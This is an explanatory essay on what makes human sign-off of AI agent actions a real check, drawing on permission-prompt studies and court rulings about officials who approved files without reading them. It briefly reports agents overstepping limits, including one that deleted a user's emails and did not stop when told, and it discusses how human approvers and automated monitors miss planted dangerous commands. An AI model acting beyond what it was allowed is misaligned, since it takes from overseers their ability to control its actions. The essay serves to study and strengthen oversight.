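# Human Approval of AI Agent Actions: What Makes a Sign-off a Real Check

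## What an approval checkpoint is and how it becomes a rubber stamp

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions through software tools, such as running commands, sending payments or editing records. Some of these actions cost money or destroy data, so the people who deploy agents often add approval checkpoints, where the agent must stop until a person, the approver, approves or refuses the proposed action. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent products as they stood in April 2026 and found such checkpoints in 15.

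An approval checkpoint works only if the approver examines the request. An approval is a rubber stamp if the person would have given it whatever the request contained. It leaves the same record as a real decision (a click, a name, a time), which is why courts had trouble telling the two apart long before AI agents existed. A clerk might once have given an official a few dozen papers a day, but an agent can produce that many requests in an hour.

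### One request, from proposal to execution

In an invented example, a company's AI purchasing agent watches stock levels, compares suppliers' offers and places orders. Every order needs a person's approval, and the agent sends 400 requests a day to two approvers. Of these requests, 396 are fine, and the approvers should refuse the other four. One of the four might repeat yesterday's order, and another might ask for ten times the intended quantity.

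To order 40 boxes of toner, the language model inside an agent writes a tool call, which is text that names the operation and gives the details it needs, such as the supplier and price. The call has no effect until the tool runs it, so a checkpoint can stop it first. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes how a separate program can sit between the agent and the tool, receive each call, and, depending on its rules, forward it, block it, or hold it and ask a person.

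Products differ a good deal in what they show the approver when a call is held. Wang and colleagues found that some ask for permission with no context and many print the raw command. A raw command can hide its effect. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 user reports of agents damaging files, and 31 of them involve prompts that displayed a command without its consequences. For instance, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorizes any code inside the script.

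The person then answers the prompt, which in its simplest form offers only approve and refuse. The most common kind in commercial products also has an option to remember the answer ("always allow"), which stops similar requests from reaching a person. If the person approves the call, the tool runs, the order goes out to the supplier and the agent continues its task. If the person refuses, the tool never receives the call, though the agent may well propose another route to the same goal.

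Software has to hold an agent's action until a person approves it, because models sometimes fail to follow instructions. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. A checkpoint would have kept the delete command from reaching the mail server until she approved it.

### An action, a plan or finished work

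In most products, people approve one action at a time, so a single task can trigger dozens of prompts. Someone approving a single order has a small, definite thing to judge, but may not see how it fits with that day's other orders.

Some products ask the user to approve a whole plan instead. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a planning mode in which it reads files and writes a proposal but doesn't edit the source code until the user accepts. Devin, Cognition's coding agent, also stops for approval of its plan. A plan is easier to judge than forty commands in a row, and the user sees it while changing course is still easy. But a plan only describes the actions to come. The purchasing agent's plan might read "restock the office for March from the usual suppliers", and an approver could sensibly accept it without having seen the order with the extra zero. Catching that error would depend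 on how actions are checked after the plan is accepted. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the documentation for Claude Code, a user who accepts a plan also chooses whether to confirm each later edit by hand or leave the later actions to an automated check.

The last option is to review finished work. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed software practitioners about how they supervise agents, and 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. This is often reasonable for code, because developers keep old versions and finished code can wait in a separate branch until somebody accepts it. Devin stops again at that point. Approval still comes before the consequence in such cases. But the purchasing agent's finished work is a set of orders that suppliers have already received. Reviewing those orders finds errors and may help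 prevent the next one, but it is not a checkpoint on the orders themselves.

### Why a high approval rate proves nothing by itself

The number that companies usually have to hand is the approval rate, the share of all requests that the approver approves. Three other quantities are needed to interpret it:

- The base rate is the share of all requests that deserve refusal. For the purchasing agent it is 4 in 400, or 1%.
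- The catch rate is the share of those bad requests that the approver refuses.
- The false refusal rate is the share of the good requests that the approver refuses.

Write *b* for the base rate, *c* for the catch rate and *f* for the false refusal rate. Then

approval rate = 1 − [*b* × *c* + (1 − *b*) × *f*].

The catch rate enters this sum only after multiplication by the base rate. When bad requests are rare, even a huge difference in catch rate barely moves the total. Here are four ways to handle the purchasing agent's 400 requests:

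| What the approvers refuse | Approval rate | Catch rate | False refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| The 4 bad orders only | 99% | 100% | 0% |
| The 4 bad orders and 8 good ones | 97% | 100% | 2% |
| 12 good orders and no bad one | 97% | 0% | 3% |

When 1% of orders are bad, a perfect approver approves 99% of orders, only one percentage point less than someone who approves everything. An approver with a 97% approval rate may have caught every bad order or none. Accuracy is no better as a measure, because someone who approves everything is right 99% of the time.

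A more useful sign is the gap between the catch rate and the false refusal rate. An approver who refuses at random or out of irritation refuses good and bad requests equally often, so the gap is zero. There is a gap only if the content of the request affects the approver's answer.

Yan measured both in an experiment with people who had no professional software background. In one arm, 34 participants approved or refused every action of an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The day had 18 actions, of which 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. The participants blocked 59.6% of those 7 and let through 94.1% of the actions that the task required. That is a catch rate of about 60% against a false refusal rate of about 6%. These people were reading, if imperfectly. (Some of the misses look more like tolerance than inattention: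 30 of the 34 let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but few would mind.)

If the purchasing agent's approvers had the same two rates, they would refuse two or three of the four bad orders and about 23 good ones, for an approval rate of 93.6%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, reports almost the same rate for Claude Code, whose users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic offered that figure as a sign of approval fatigue, the decline in attention as a person answers more requests. It may be, but moderately careful reviewers could produce the same number.

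By August, users were approving 97% of permission requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) concedes that most of these requests probably concern safe, routine commands, but argues that so high a rate still suggests reflexive clicking. It notes that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. This contrast makes it hard to believe that users are simply agreeable, but the two percentages measure different things. In Anthropic's documentation, the negative answer to a plan is "No, keep planning", which lets the user say what to change, so many of the rejected plans may be drafts under revision. Users don't revise a delete command in the same way. Plans are also longer and probably contain something objectionable more often. The 39% shows that people engage with plans, but not how often they catch a bad plan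 or a bad permission request.

Settings files are stronger evidence of impatience because they show people removing the prompts. Anthropic found that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a prompt, and most of these rules were broad enough to let nearly any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Of the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, 80 involved automatic approval of this sort. Automatically approved actions are also missing from the approval rate, which counts only the prompts people still receive.

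Of the 107 practitioners who answered Salerno and colleagues' questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 20.6% said they approve by default, while 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. People probably overstate their own diligence, so measuring how often approvers catch bad requests requires giving them some and recording how many they reject.

### Anthropic's August 2026 study

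Anthropic did this on a large scale. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They worked with Claude Code in an environment built for the purpose. They knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about permission prompts. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed. This kind of prompt is a planted request, meaning a deliberately bad request, harmless if approved, inserted to see whether the approver refuses it.

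The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. Anthropic then compared them with auto mode, a Claude Code feature in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved and let through 6 that they had refused.

By subtraction, 137 commands were stopped by both the testers and the automated check, and 110 got past both. The automated check missed 116, of which the testers caught 6, or about 5%. Placing these reviewers behind the automated check would have raised the overall catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. A second reviewer is worth having only if they catch what the first one misses, and these testers caught very little of it.

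Testers also did worse as a session went on. Those who met the dangerous command early refused it about 17% of the time, while those who met it after 50 or more prompts refused it about 5% of the time. The automated check's rate stayed flat. Real users reject 3% of ordinary prompts. If the testers treated ordinary prompts similarly (Anthropic gives no false refusal rate for them), then early in a session they refused a dangerous command several times as often as a routine one, but after 50 prompts they refused both at nearly the same rate. Their approval by then would have been close to a rubber stamp, because the content of the request made very little difference to their answer.

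This result calls for caution. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, published it in the announcement that made auto mode the default. Anthropic also chose the commands and did not print them in the announcement, so readers cannot judge how obvious the danger was. The testers' qualifications are a little unclear, which matters because a person who cannot read a shell command will not refuse one for the right reason. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers" in the text but "paid developers" in the chart caption, as quoted by Willison (2026) in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

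The testers were not working on their own projects either. They were using a vendor's practice environment with no production database to lose, and may reasonably have assumed that nothing there could do damage. This would make them more careless than an engineer at work. But they also knew that someone was evaluating them, which tends to make people more careful. I would guess the first effect is larger, but the study cannot separate the two.

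Each tester also saw only one planted command, so the study gives an average across testers and cannot show whether a minority read every prompt or most read occasionally. For the same reason, the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people at different points in their sessions. If the testers who got through 50 prompts were fast clickers from the start, some of the decline is due to that and not to fatigue. Anthropic does not report how many testers fell into each group.

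The automated check probably looks better here than it would on harder cases. In Anthropic's own March evaluation, it let through 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded what the user authorized. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous tasks and found a miss rate well above what Anthropic had reported, partly because some file edits never reached the check. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, accepts that constant confirmation does not produce safe behavior, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got past the check.

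Evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment but less conclusive. Anthropic had a model re-grade sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Among sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode, and people who approve by hand may be doing riskier work. Anthropic still recommends that a person review high-stakes changes to production systems.

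The human reviewers in the experiment did poorly even allowing for these objections. If the experiment's setting halved their vigilance, their true catch rate would still be only about 27%, and nearly three in four dangerous commands would go through. But the study doesn't establish that people are bad at reviewing agent actions in general. Participants in Yan's experiment caught about 60% of the unrequested actions, most of which were milder than anything Anthropic planted. They saw only 18 requests, each with a plain description, and more than a third of the requests were bad. Anthropic's testers could face 50 or more prompts with a single bad one among them. The experiments differ in too many ways to say which difference explains the gap, but the catch rate evidently depends on the checkpoint as much as on the reviewer.

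The purchasing agent's approvers see one bad order in every hundred, which makes their situation much more like that of Anthropic's testers. If they matched those testers' average performance, then every two days they would stop about one bad order and let seven through. Assuming they never refused a good order, their approval rate would be 99.9%, compared with 99% for approvers who made no mistakes.

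## How courts infer from time and volume that nobody decided

Courts in several countries have found that officials signed without deciding, mostly by comparing how much there was to read with how long the official had to read it. A court cannot test an official with a planted bad request, as a company can when it doubts its approvers, because the decision is months old by the time someone challenges the signature. The judge has only a file, some emails and a signed page saying that the official considered everything.

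When a statute gives a decision to a particular official, the person affected is entitled to have that official think about the case. If the official did not, the decision is invalid, even if a careful official would have reached the same result, so the challenger does not have to show that the decision was wrong. The official may usually then decide again. Judges are strict about ruling only on whether the official considered the case, because they have no authority to replace the official's view with their own, and finding that an official cannot have read the case can turn into finding that the official should have decided it the other way.

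### The presumption that officials did their job

Courts presume that public officers have properly done their duties unless there is clear evidence to the contrary, as the US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Chemical Foundation* (1926). Lawyers call this the presumption of regularity. In practice, a signature counts as evidence of a decision, and the challenger has to produce evidence against it.

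US courts make that hard, because they also restrict questions about what an official was thinking. The rule comes from the Morgan cases, a long dispute over the fees that the Secretary of Agriculture set for traders at the Kansas City stockyards. In 1936 the Supreme Court held that the one who decides must hear, meaning the Secretary had to consider the evidence and argument himself, although his staff could sift it first. The traders then questioned a Secretary about how much of the record he had read. In 1941 the Court said he should never have been questioned this way, because officials, like judges, should not be cross-examined about how they reached a decision.

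In *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a highway through a Memphis park that the Secretary of Transportation had approved without formal findings. The Court said that the presumption of regularity did not protect him from a thorough review, and that a court could require the officials involved to testify if the record explained too little. Where an official has made formal findings, however, the challenger must make a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior before a court can require that testimony. An official who signs a page of reasons is therefore better protected from questioning than one who signs nothing, even if somebody else wrote the page.

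Australian courts also put the burden of proof on the challenger and ask for clear evidence, but they are readier to draw conclusions from an official's silence. Under *Jones v Dunkel*, a 1959 High Court decision, if a party fails without explanation to call a witness who knows what happened, the court may infer that the witness would not have helped that party. The court may also be more confident in drawing other inferences against that party. This adverse inference can strengthen a case that already has some evidence behind it, but it cannot substitute for missing evidence.

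### Two visas in 43 minutes

The fullest example of this reasoning is the Federal Court of Australia's *Carrascalao v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2017). Mr Carrascalao and Mr Taulahi had lived in Australia since childhood. The immigration minister had cancelled their visas, citing their links to motorcycle gangs. At 4:15 pm on 14 December 2016, the court set the cancellations aside and ordered the men's immediate release. The minister cancelled both visas again that evening, while the men were still in detention.

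Only the minister personally could make this decision, and the law did not require him to hear from the men first. He accepted that he had to consider the merits of each case. To explain what considering involves, the judges cited *Tickner v Chapman*, a 1995 ruling on a minister's duty to consider representations about an Aboriginal heritage site. Chief Justice Black wrote in that case that considering a document involves an "active intellectual process" directed at it. A minister may give an argument little weight, but he must first know what it is.

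Emails established almost to the minute how long the minister had. The department sent his office the Carrascalao file, about 370 pages, at 7:37 pm and the Taulahi file, about 330 pages, at 7:43. At 7:49 one of his staff texted a departmental officer, "I should have it sorted in 40 min". The minister signed the Taulahi cancellation at 8:18 and the Carrascalao cancellation at 8:25. Allowing five minutes for printing, the judges concluded that he had at most 43 minutes for both files. If he finished one before starting the other, he had at most 30 minutes for one and 13 for the other.

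Seven hundred pages in 43 minutes is less than four seconds a page. But the court did not say the minister had to read every page, and it accepted that ministers may use accurate summaries. The department's two submissions came to 22 pages and the draft reasons to 19. A quick reader could read those 41 pages in 43 minutes, so the arithmetic was not enough to settle the case without other facts.

The submissions called for a decision "after considering all of the material" and referred the minister to the attachments, so he at least had to work out which of them he needed to open. He could not have started early, because a departmental official had instructed colleagues that afternoon to show him only the final versions, and nobody gave evidence that they had done otherwise. The judges gave him some credit for knowing something of both cases, since he had cancelled the same visas seven or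 eight months before. But he offered no evidence of what he remembered, and the cases had changed. His first decisions had relied on confidential information that the second ones left out, and Mr Carrascalao's lawyer had sent new material that afternoon.

The government had largely created the hurry itself. Two weeks earlier, the minister's chief of staff had asked for urgent advice on how to prevent the men's release if the court ruled against the minister, and had mentioned how important the policy was to him. This explains why the minister might have signed without reading, though it does not prove that he had already made up his mind. The court also thought the decision called for particular care, because it could separate the men from their families and the men had no right to be heard beforehand.

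The minister had signed statements to the contrary. He had declared that he had considered all the information before him, and his reasons repeatedly used the phrases "noted", "considered" and "had regard to". The department had drafted both sets of reasons, and he signed them without changing a word. The judges counted these statements against him because, if each phrase reported a real state of mind, forming so many would have taken considerable time, which he did not have. The court accepted that he may sincerely have believed he had given the cases full consideration, but held that his belief could not settle the matter.

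Neither the minister nor his chief of staff gave evidence. The judges treated this as strengthening the inference they had already drawn from the timeline. They followed a 1996 case in which another minister had at most a few days to do reading that would have taken "some days". The trial judge in that case adjourned the hearing to let the minister supply further evidence, but the minister supplied none.

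The court set aside both cancellations and again ordered the men's release, but stressed that it had no view on whether they should keep their visas. It also rejected Mr Carrascalao's argument that the minister had paid only lip service to his lawyer's letters. The letters were short, and the department had summarized them. The limited time and the volume of papers were evidence that the minister could not have considered the whole file, but they did not show that he had missed any particular part of it.

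### Eleven minutes, then an hour

A minister who has too little time for a file cannot have considered it properly, but cases are harder when he might have had enough. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration and Border Protection* (2019), a file of about 130 pages reached the minister's desk at 9:16 one morning in August 2017. He could not cancel Frederick Chetcuti's visa again until a court had formally quashed his earlier cancellation. News of that order reached his office at 10:14, and he signed a new cancellation at 10:25.

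The minister conceded that 11 minutes would have been too short. (The trial judge had needed more than 20 minutes for one 46-page attachment.) But the minister argued that he could have started reading at 9:16, which would have given him 69 minutes, and nobody had recorded when he picked up the file. An entry in the document system supported him. It described the file as ready for him to consider while he waited for the order, which would have been a sensible use of the time. Other documents suggested that his office meant him to start after the order. The email at 10:14 described him as "now able to consider the submission".

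Two of the three judges concluded that the minister had probably started after 10:14. They drew an adverse inference because he had not called the liaison officer, who probably knew when he began, as a witness. They also relied on a mistake in the record he had signed, which said he had considered all the information provided by Mr Chetcuti or on his behalf. There was none, because nobody had told Mr Chetcuti that a new decision was coming. The majority thought a minister who had spent an hour on the file would probably have noticed the mistake.

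Justice O'Callaghan dissented. He thought it likely that the minister had read the file while waiting, since he had agreed to the order and knew it was coming. In the judge's view, the mistake showed nothing about how long anyone had spent on the file, because it was only stock words left in at the top of a form. This is a fair objection, since people who read a contract closely may still skip the printed heading. The mistake is better evidence that the minister did not read the form than that he did not read the file, and the majority's case would have been weak without it.

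The government cancelled Mr Chetcuti's visa again on the day of that judgment. This time a different minister made the decision, and his office reported that he had spent an hour on more than 160 pages. The Federal Court of Australia's *Chetcuti v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2020) let the decision stand. Justice Bromberg rejected the government's argument that the only question was whether the minister could possibly have done the necessary thinking in the time. A decision fails if the time was too short for even a cursory reading. Having enough time for a cursory reading does not show that the official gave the case real thought, so the court still has to look at what he did.

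Mr Chetcuti had little to offer on that point. He relied on the seriousness of removing a man who had lived in Australia for over 70 years, and on two errors that the minister had left in the draft reasons. One wrongly described some material as confidential, and the other was about who had warned him in 2012. The judge considered both errors minor and noted that the reasons showed a clear understanding of how long Mr Chetcuti had lived in the country. Mr Chetcuti bore the burden of proof and did not meet it.

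A challenge to a decision based on a still larger file failed in the Federal Court of Australia's *Po'oi v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs* (2025). The minister had worked through several visa cases over a weekend in June 2024, and his brief on Victoria Po'oi's case ran to 414 pages. The decision page recorded that he had spent 1 hour and 40 minutes on it. Her lawyer argued that this could not have been enough, though he accepted that the minister did not have to read every word. Justice McElwaine asked how much the minister did have to read and got no clear answer. The judge refused to work out how long the brief should have taken, because that would have meant guessing at the minister's reading ability and choosing for him which documents mattered.

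The government also brought a good witness, a liaison officer who described how she checked that every attachment reached the minister's office. She remembered that he had put another file aside until someone gave him a transcript of an audio recording, and had asked whether an attachment in a third file was the right one. This evidence differs from a record of time spent, because a person who is not reading has no reason to ask for a transcript. It concerned other files, but it made the recorded time easier to believe. The judge declined to draw an adverse inference from the minister's own absence.

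| Decision | Material | Time | Average per page | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrascalao and Taulahi, 2016 | About 700 pages | At most 43 minutes | Under 4 seconds | Set aside |
| Chetcuti, 2017 | About 130 pages | At most 11 minutes, as the majority found | About 5 seconds | Set aside, 2–1 |
| Chetcuti, 2019 | More than 160 pages | About 1 hour | At most 22 seconds | Upheld |
| Po'oi, 2024 | 414 pages | 1 hour 40 minutes | About 14 seconds | Upheld |

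No judge applied a speed limit, and the four decisions in this table are too few to place one between 5 and 14 seconds a page. The second row also depends on a disputed fact. If the minister had begun reading at 9:16, he would have had about 32 seconds a page, more than in either decision that survived.

In the last two cases, the minister or his office reported the time spent. The department had probably learned from earlier litigation to ask for it. But an official who signs without reading could write "1 hour" almost as easily as "considered". A time that a computer records is harder to dispute.

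### Four seconds on a computer log

The US District Court for the District of New Jersey decided *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP* in 2014. The defendant, a debt-collection law firm, had sued Mr Bock for about $8,000 on a credit card account. Software and non-lawyers did nearly all the preparation. They checked whether the debtor was dead or bankrupt, whether the address was valid and whether the time limit for suing had passed, and then filled in a standard complaint. One lawyer, Ralph Gulko, reviewed the finished complaints. He compared the draft on one screen with the client's data on another. If they matched and there were no warning flags, he typed "GD", for "good", which added his electronic signature.

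Computer records showed that he had Mr Bock's file open for four seconds. He reviewed 673 complaints that day, approved 663 and rejected 10.

Judge McNulty accepted the automation, writing that the law "does not mandate drudgery", but objected that the signature was misleading to Mr Bock. US debt collection law forbids collectors to make misleading statements, including falsely implying that a communication comes from a lawyer. A signed complaint implies that a lawyer has formed a professional judgment about the claim. The judge held that it is misleading unless the lawyer has drafted or carefully reviewed it and has made a reasonable inquiry into whether the facts and the law support it. The lawyer could not have made that inquiry in the four seconds spent on the complaint against Mr Bock.

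More time at the same two screens would not have been enough either. The complaint first alleged that the firm's client, a debt buyer, now owned Mr Bock's account, but nobody at the firm and none of its software had looked at the document that transferred the debt or at the credit card agreement. All the earlier checks compared the client's data with other data, so they could not replace the lawyer's judgment about whether there was a valid claim. The judge added that the four seconds might have counted for less if Mr Gulko had learned what those documents said in some other way.

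The ten rejections suggest that Mr Gulko's answer did depend on some of what a complaint contained. A bankruptcy flag or a mismatched name could have stopped him, but he could not have seen from his screens that the client did not own the debt. His approval was therefore a check on clerical errors but not on the merits of the claim. The same can easily happen with an AI agent, whose approver may notice a misspelled supplier name but have no way of seeing that the company doesn't need the goods.

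The case also shows how much a log adds to a daily total. If Mr Gulko had spent an eight-hour day on nothing else, he would have had an average of 43 seconds for each of the 673 complaints. From the total alone, a court could not have ruled out that he spent ten minutes on Mr Bock's complaint and hurried through the others, but the log ruled that out. Approval software for AI agents can similarly record when each request was opened and answered, which shows the most time the approver could have spent reading it. The actual time may be shorter, because a request can sit open on the screen while the approver is at lunch.

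An appeals court later vacated the judgment so that Judge McNulty could decide whether Mr Bock had suffered the kind of harm that allows a person to sue in federal court. In *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler & Pressler, LLP* (2017), the US District Court for the District of New Jersey found that he had and re-entered the judgment, with the agreed damages of $1,000. The firm had argued that poor review could have harmed only its client, since Mr Bock did not deny owing the money. The judge answered that this law gives consumers no right to a lawyer's review, but does give them a right to the truth about whether it took place. *Bock* is therefore narrower than the Australian cases, where the visa holder was entitled to have someone actually consider the case, but the court's reasoning about how much a lawyer can review in four seconds does not depend on that difference.

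### Tax approvals in bulk

Section 153D of India's Income Tax Act may be the closest legal parallel to an approval checkpoint. After a tax raid, an officer below the rank of Joint Commissioner cannot issue an assessment until a superior has approved the draft. Superiors often receive these drafts in large batches shortly before a legal deadline.

In the Delhi High Court's *Pr. Commissioner of Income Tax-15 versus Shiv Kumar Nayyar* (2024), the approving officer had cleared 43 cases on 30 December 2018, the same day he received the drafts in Mr Nayyar's case. The total became known because another taxpayer in the family group filed a freedom of information request. The officer approved seven years of Mr Nayyar's assessments in a single letter, although the statute requires approval for each year, and he did not mention in it that he had read the drafts. The tax authority argued that he could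 approve the case quickly because he had followed it from its early days. The court was not persuaded and let stand a tribunal's ruling that the assessment was illegal.

It relied on two earlier rulings from other Indian courts. In the Allahabad case, an officer had approved 85 cases in a day, which the judges called humanly impossible to do properly. In the Orissa case, the drafts had arrived two days before the deadline. The court held that an approving officer need not give elaborate reasons but must leave some indication of having examined the drafts.

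The Delhi High Court's *Principal Commissioner of Income Tax-7 versus M/S Shivgori Builders Pvt* (2025) repeats a tribunal's finding that an officer approved 246 assessments by "a single approval letter". But the tribunal's own breakdown lists five dates in February and March 2013, with batches of 62, 37, 54, 24 and 69. The officer therefore seems to have used the same wording in five letters, the largest of which covered 69 assessments. The smaller batches help his case only a little, because in the quoted wording he approved the drafts "as proposed" and asked for the final orders to go out well before the deadline. According to the tribunal, none of the approvals referred to the seized documents on which the assessments were supposed to be based.

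In November 2025 the Bombay High Court dismissed more than 60 appeals by the tax authority in a similar dispute. LiveLaw's *Mechanical 'Rubber-Stamp' Approval U/S 153D Vitiates Entire Search Assessment* (2025) reports the taxpayers' argument that an officer had issued more than 30 approvals within minutes. The court accepted that the officer had rushed them. The more damaging evidence was that the drafts already contained the approval's date and number when they reached the officer, according to ABCAUS's summary of the judgment, *Over 30 approvals u/s 153D granted within minutes amounted to total non-application* (2025). Whoever wrote the drafts had treated approval as certain.

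The officer had also approved an assessment of a company for a year before the company existed, and others that applied a tax provision to years before Parliament had enacted it. Errors like these can reveal whether an approver is reading, just as deliberately planted requests do. They are stronger evidence than speed that the officer had not read the files carefully, because some people do read fast, but nobody who had read the file with any care would approve taxing a company that did not yet exist.

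The tax authority objected that the tribunal had found such discrepancies in only four or five cases but had thrown out every case. The objection has some statistical force, since an officer could be careless with five files and careful with the rest. But the approvals all used the same wording, and the officer had rushed them all. The authority also said that the two officials had routinely discussed the cases. The court answered that if they had, it was hard to see how so many glaring errors had survived.

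Indian courts pay close attention to the wording of an approval. In related cases about reopening old tax years, they have held that a bare "Yes" above a signature is not enough, but have accepted "Yes, I am satisfied". Those extra words are easy to add, and similar statements have not always been enough. The Bombay approvals failed even though they claimed to rest on a "perusal of records", and the minister in *Carrascalao* lost despite his many statements that he had considered the material. Courts will count the absence of such words against an official, but the words prove very little when other evidence suggests that the official didn't consider the matter.

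### When courts refuse to draw the inference

US courts have drawn the opposite conclusion from similar numbers. In *Albathani v. INS* (2003), a member of the Board of Immigration Appeals had rejected a man's asylum appeal without writing an opinion. The member had decided more than 50 cases that day, or about one every ten minutes over nine hours. A federal appeals court would not infer from this that the member had neglected the case, though it said that evidence of systematic rule-breaking by the Board would have made a difference.

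Over a day of the same length, the Delhi officer would have had about twelve and a half minutes for each of his 43 approvals, slightly more than the Board member had per case. The Indian courts still rejected his approvals, so time per case does not explain the different outcomes. The US court presumed that the member had done his job, and the only evidence against this was a daily total. The Indian courts expected the approval itself to show some sign of thought, and found none.

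The two tasks differed as well. The Board member was reviewing a decision that an immigration judge had already explained, and the rules let him affirm it without adding reasons of his own. The appeals court could examine the immigration judge's reasons directly. Ten minutes may be enough to confirm that a reasoned decision contains no serious error, especially in a routine case, but it is much less likely to be enough to check several years of someone's tax affairs against seized documents.

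Judges' own approvals can be even faster. For *Unwarranted Warrants?* (Harvard Law Review, 2025), Miguel de Figueiredo, Brett Hashimoto and Dane Thorley studied more than 33,000 reviews of search warrant applications in Utah. Police there submit applications through an electronic system that records when a judge opens and answers each one. Judges approved more than 93% of applications on first submission and 98% eventually. The median review took three minutes, and in one case out of ten the judge approved the application within 60 seconds of opening it.

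These logs resemble the one in *Bock*, and they cover far more decisions than any lawsuit could. They are troubling, since a warrant lets the police search someone who has had no chance to object. But the high approval rate proves little by itself, since officers and prosecutors may screen out poor applications beforehand. The times are more informative, though approving a short, familiar kind of application in one minute is very different from approving a long, unusual one that quickly. Even with times broken down by length, someone would have to reread the applications without knowing what the judges had decided to find out how many of the quick approvals were mistakes.

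## What an official may adopt from a summary or a draft

Even officials with enough time to read a file often read only what their staff have written about it. Courts largely accept this, because a minister who read every document would have time to make few decisions. In *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2024), seven judges of the High Court of Australia upheld the decision of a minister who had read only a summary and a set of draft reasons.

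### A binder with 213 unread pages

Joseph McQueen, a US citizen, had lived in Australia for more than 20 years when he went to prison for drug offences in 2019. The length of his sentence required the government to cancel his visa. He could then try to persuade the immigration minister that there was "another reason" to restore it. The material on that question came to 213 pages, including his handwritten account of his life, letters from his partner and children, medical information, and a parole board's decision that his release would not be an unacceptable risk to the community.

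The minister could have left the case to an official but chose to decide it himself. His department gave him a ring binder containing a 13-page submission that summarized Mr McQueen's case, 15 pages of draft reasons for refusing him, and the 213 pages. The binder reached him in Canberra at about 10 am on 13 April 2021, and he signed the refusal at home in Sydney at about 4:20 pm the next day. The trial judge thought the documents needed at least an hour, so the minister was not short of time, unlike the minister in *Carrascalao*.

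The reasons the minister signed stated that he had considered Mr McQueen's representations and supporting documents. The courts did not accept this. In the Federal Court of Australia's *Minister for Immigration, Citizenship and Multicultural Affairs v McQueen* (2022), three appeal judges noted that the documents in the binder had no handwritten marks, and that the binder's first page and "sign here" tabs encouraged him to choose an outcome from the summary alone. A photograph also showed the signed page on the lap of someone behind a steering wheel, which suggested haste. The minister offered no evidence that he had opened the attachments, and by the time the case reached the High Court he no longer disputed the finding. He had probably treated the summary and the documents as the same thing, and the appeal judges did not think he had lied.

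### Why two courts said he had to read the letters

In *McQueen v Minister for Immigration, Citizenship, Migrant Services and Multicultural Affairs* (2022), the trial judge in the Federal Court of Australia rejected the claim that the minister had rubber-stamped his department's work. He found that the minister had made up his own mind, but from the summary alone. A minister may take facts and technical advice from his department. In the judge's view, though, weighing what a person has written in his own defence is the decision itself, and condensing such letters tends to remove their detail and nuance.

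The appeal judges agreed. Mr McQueen was trying to persuade someone, with the odds against him and his liberty at stake. If an official had refused him, he could have asked a tribunal for a fresh decision, and explained his letters and added to them there. The minister's choice to decide personally removed that option, so the letters were his only chance. The judges also saw no need for hurry, and said that a minister who doesn't want to do the reading can delegate the case.

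They gave examples of what the summary had lost. Mr McQueen had written a 14-page letter to the parole board, and the department had spread its contents across the headings of a government policy. His partner had written repeatedly over several years. In one letter she asked the minister to let him come home on parole, and the authorities took him into immigration detention the next day. The summary combined that letter with her other statements, so a reader would not have noticed the timing or the repetition.

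The appeal judges accepted that the minister did not have to read every word. But they never said how closely he did have to read, and the High Court counted this against them. A year later, Victoria Po'oi's lawyer could not answer the same question.

### What the High Court asked of the summary

The High Court relied on its 1986 decision in *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend*. In that case, a commissioner had recommended granting land to its traditional Aboriginal owners. The mining company Peko-Wallsend had since told the government that the commissioner's report understated what the company would lose, but the department did not tell the minister who made the decision. The court ruled against the minister. Chief Justice Gibbs said that a minister need not read all the papers and may rely on a summary, which may leave out insignificant facts. But he said that if the summary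 leaves out a material fact that the minister is bound to consider, the minister has not considered it and the decision is invalid. Justice Brennan added that the minister's ignorance of the fact does not protect the decision.

This rule treats the department's knowledge as the minister's own. He may therefore use its work without giving up his power to decide, but its mistakes also count as his.

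In *McQueen*, the High Court held that nothing in the visa law displaced this rule. The law required the minister to understand Mr McQueen's case, but not to learn of it in any particular way. He could read only a summary, provided the material was suitable for summary and the summary was accurate and gave "a full account of the essential content".

The judges accepted that the original letters might have made a different impression on the minister. But they regarded the handwriting, colorful language and extra family detail as elaboration of the kind any summary leaves out. A court that asked whether the originals would have been more persuasive would be speculating about the merits. Justices Jagot and Beech-Jones wrote separately that the challenger must point to something so important that a minister who did not know it could not be said to have considered the case. Differences in tone,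 emphasis or emotional force are not enough. Mr McQueen lost because his lawyers had not identified any error in the summary or any particular argument missing from it.

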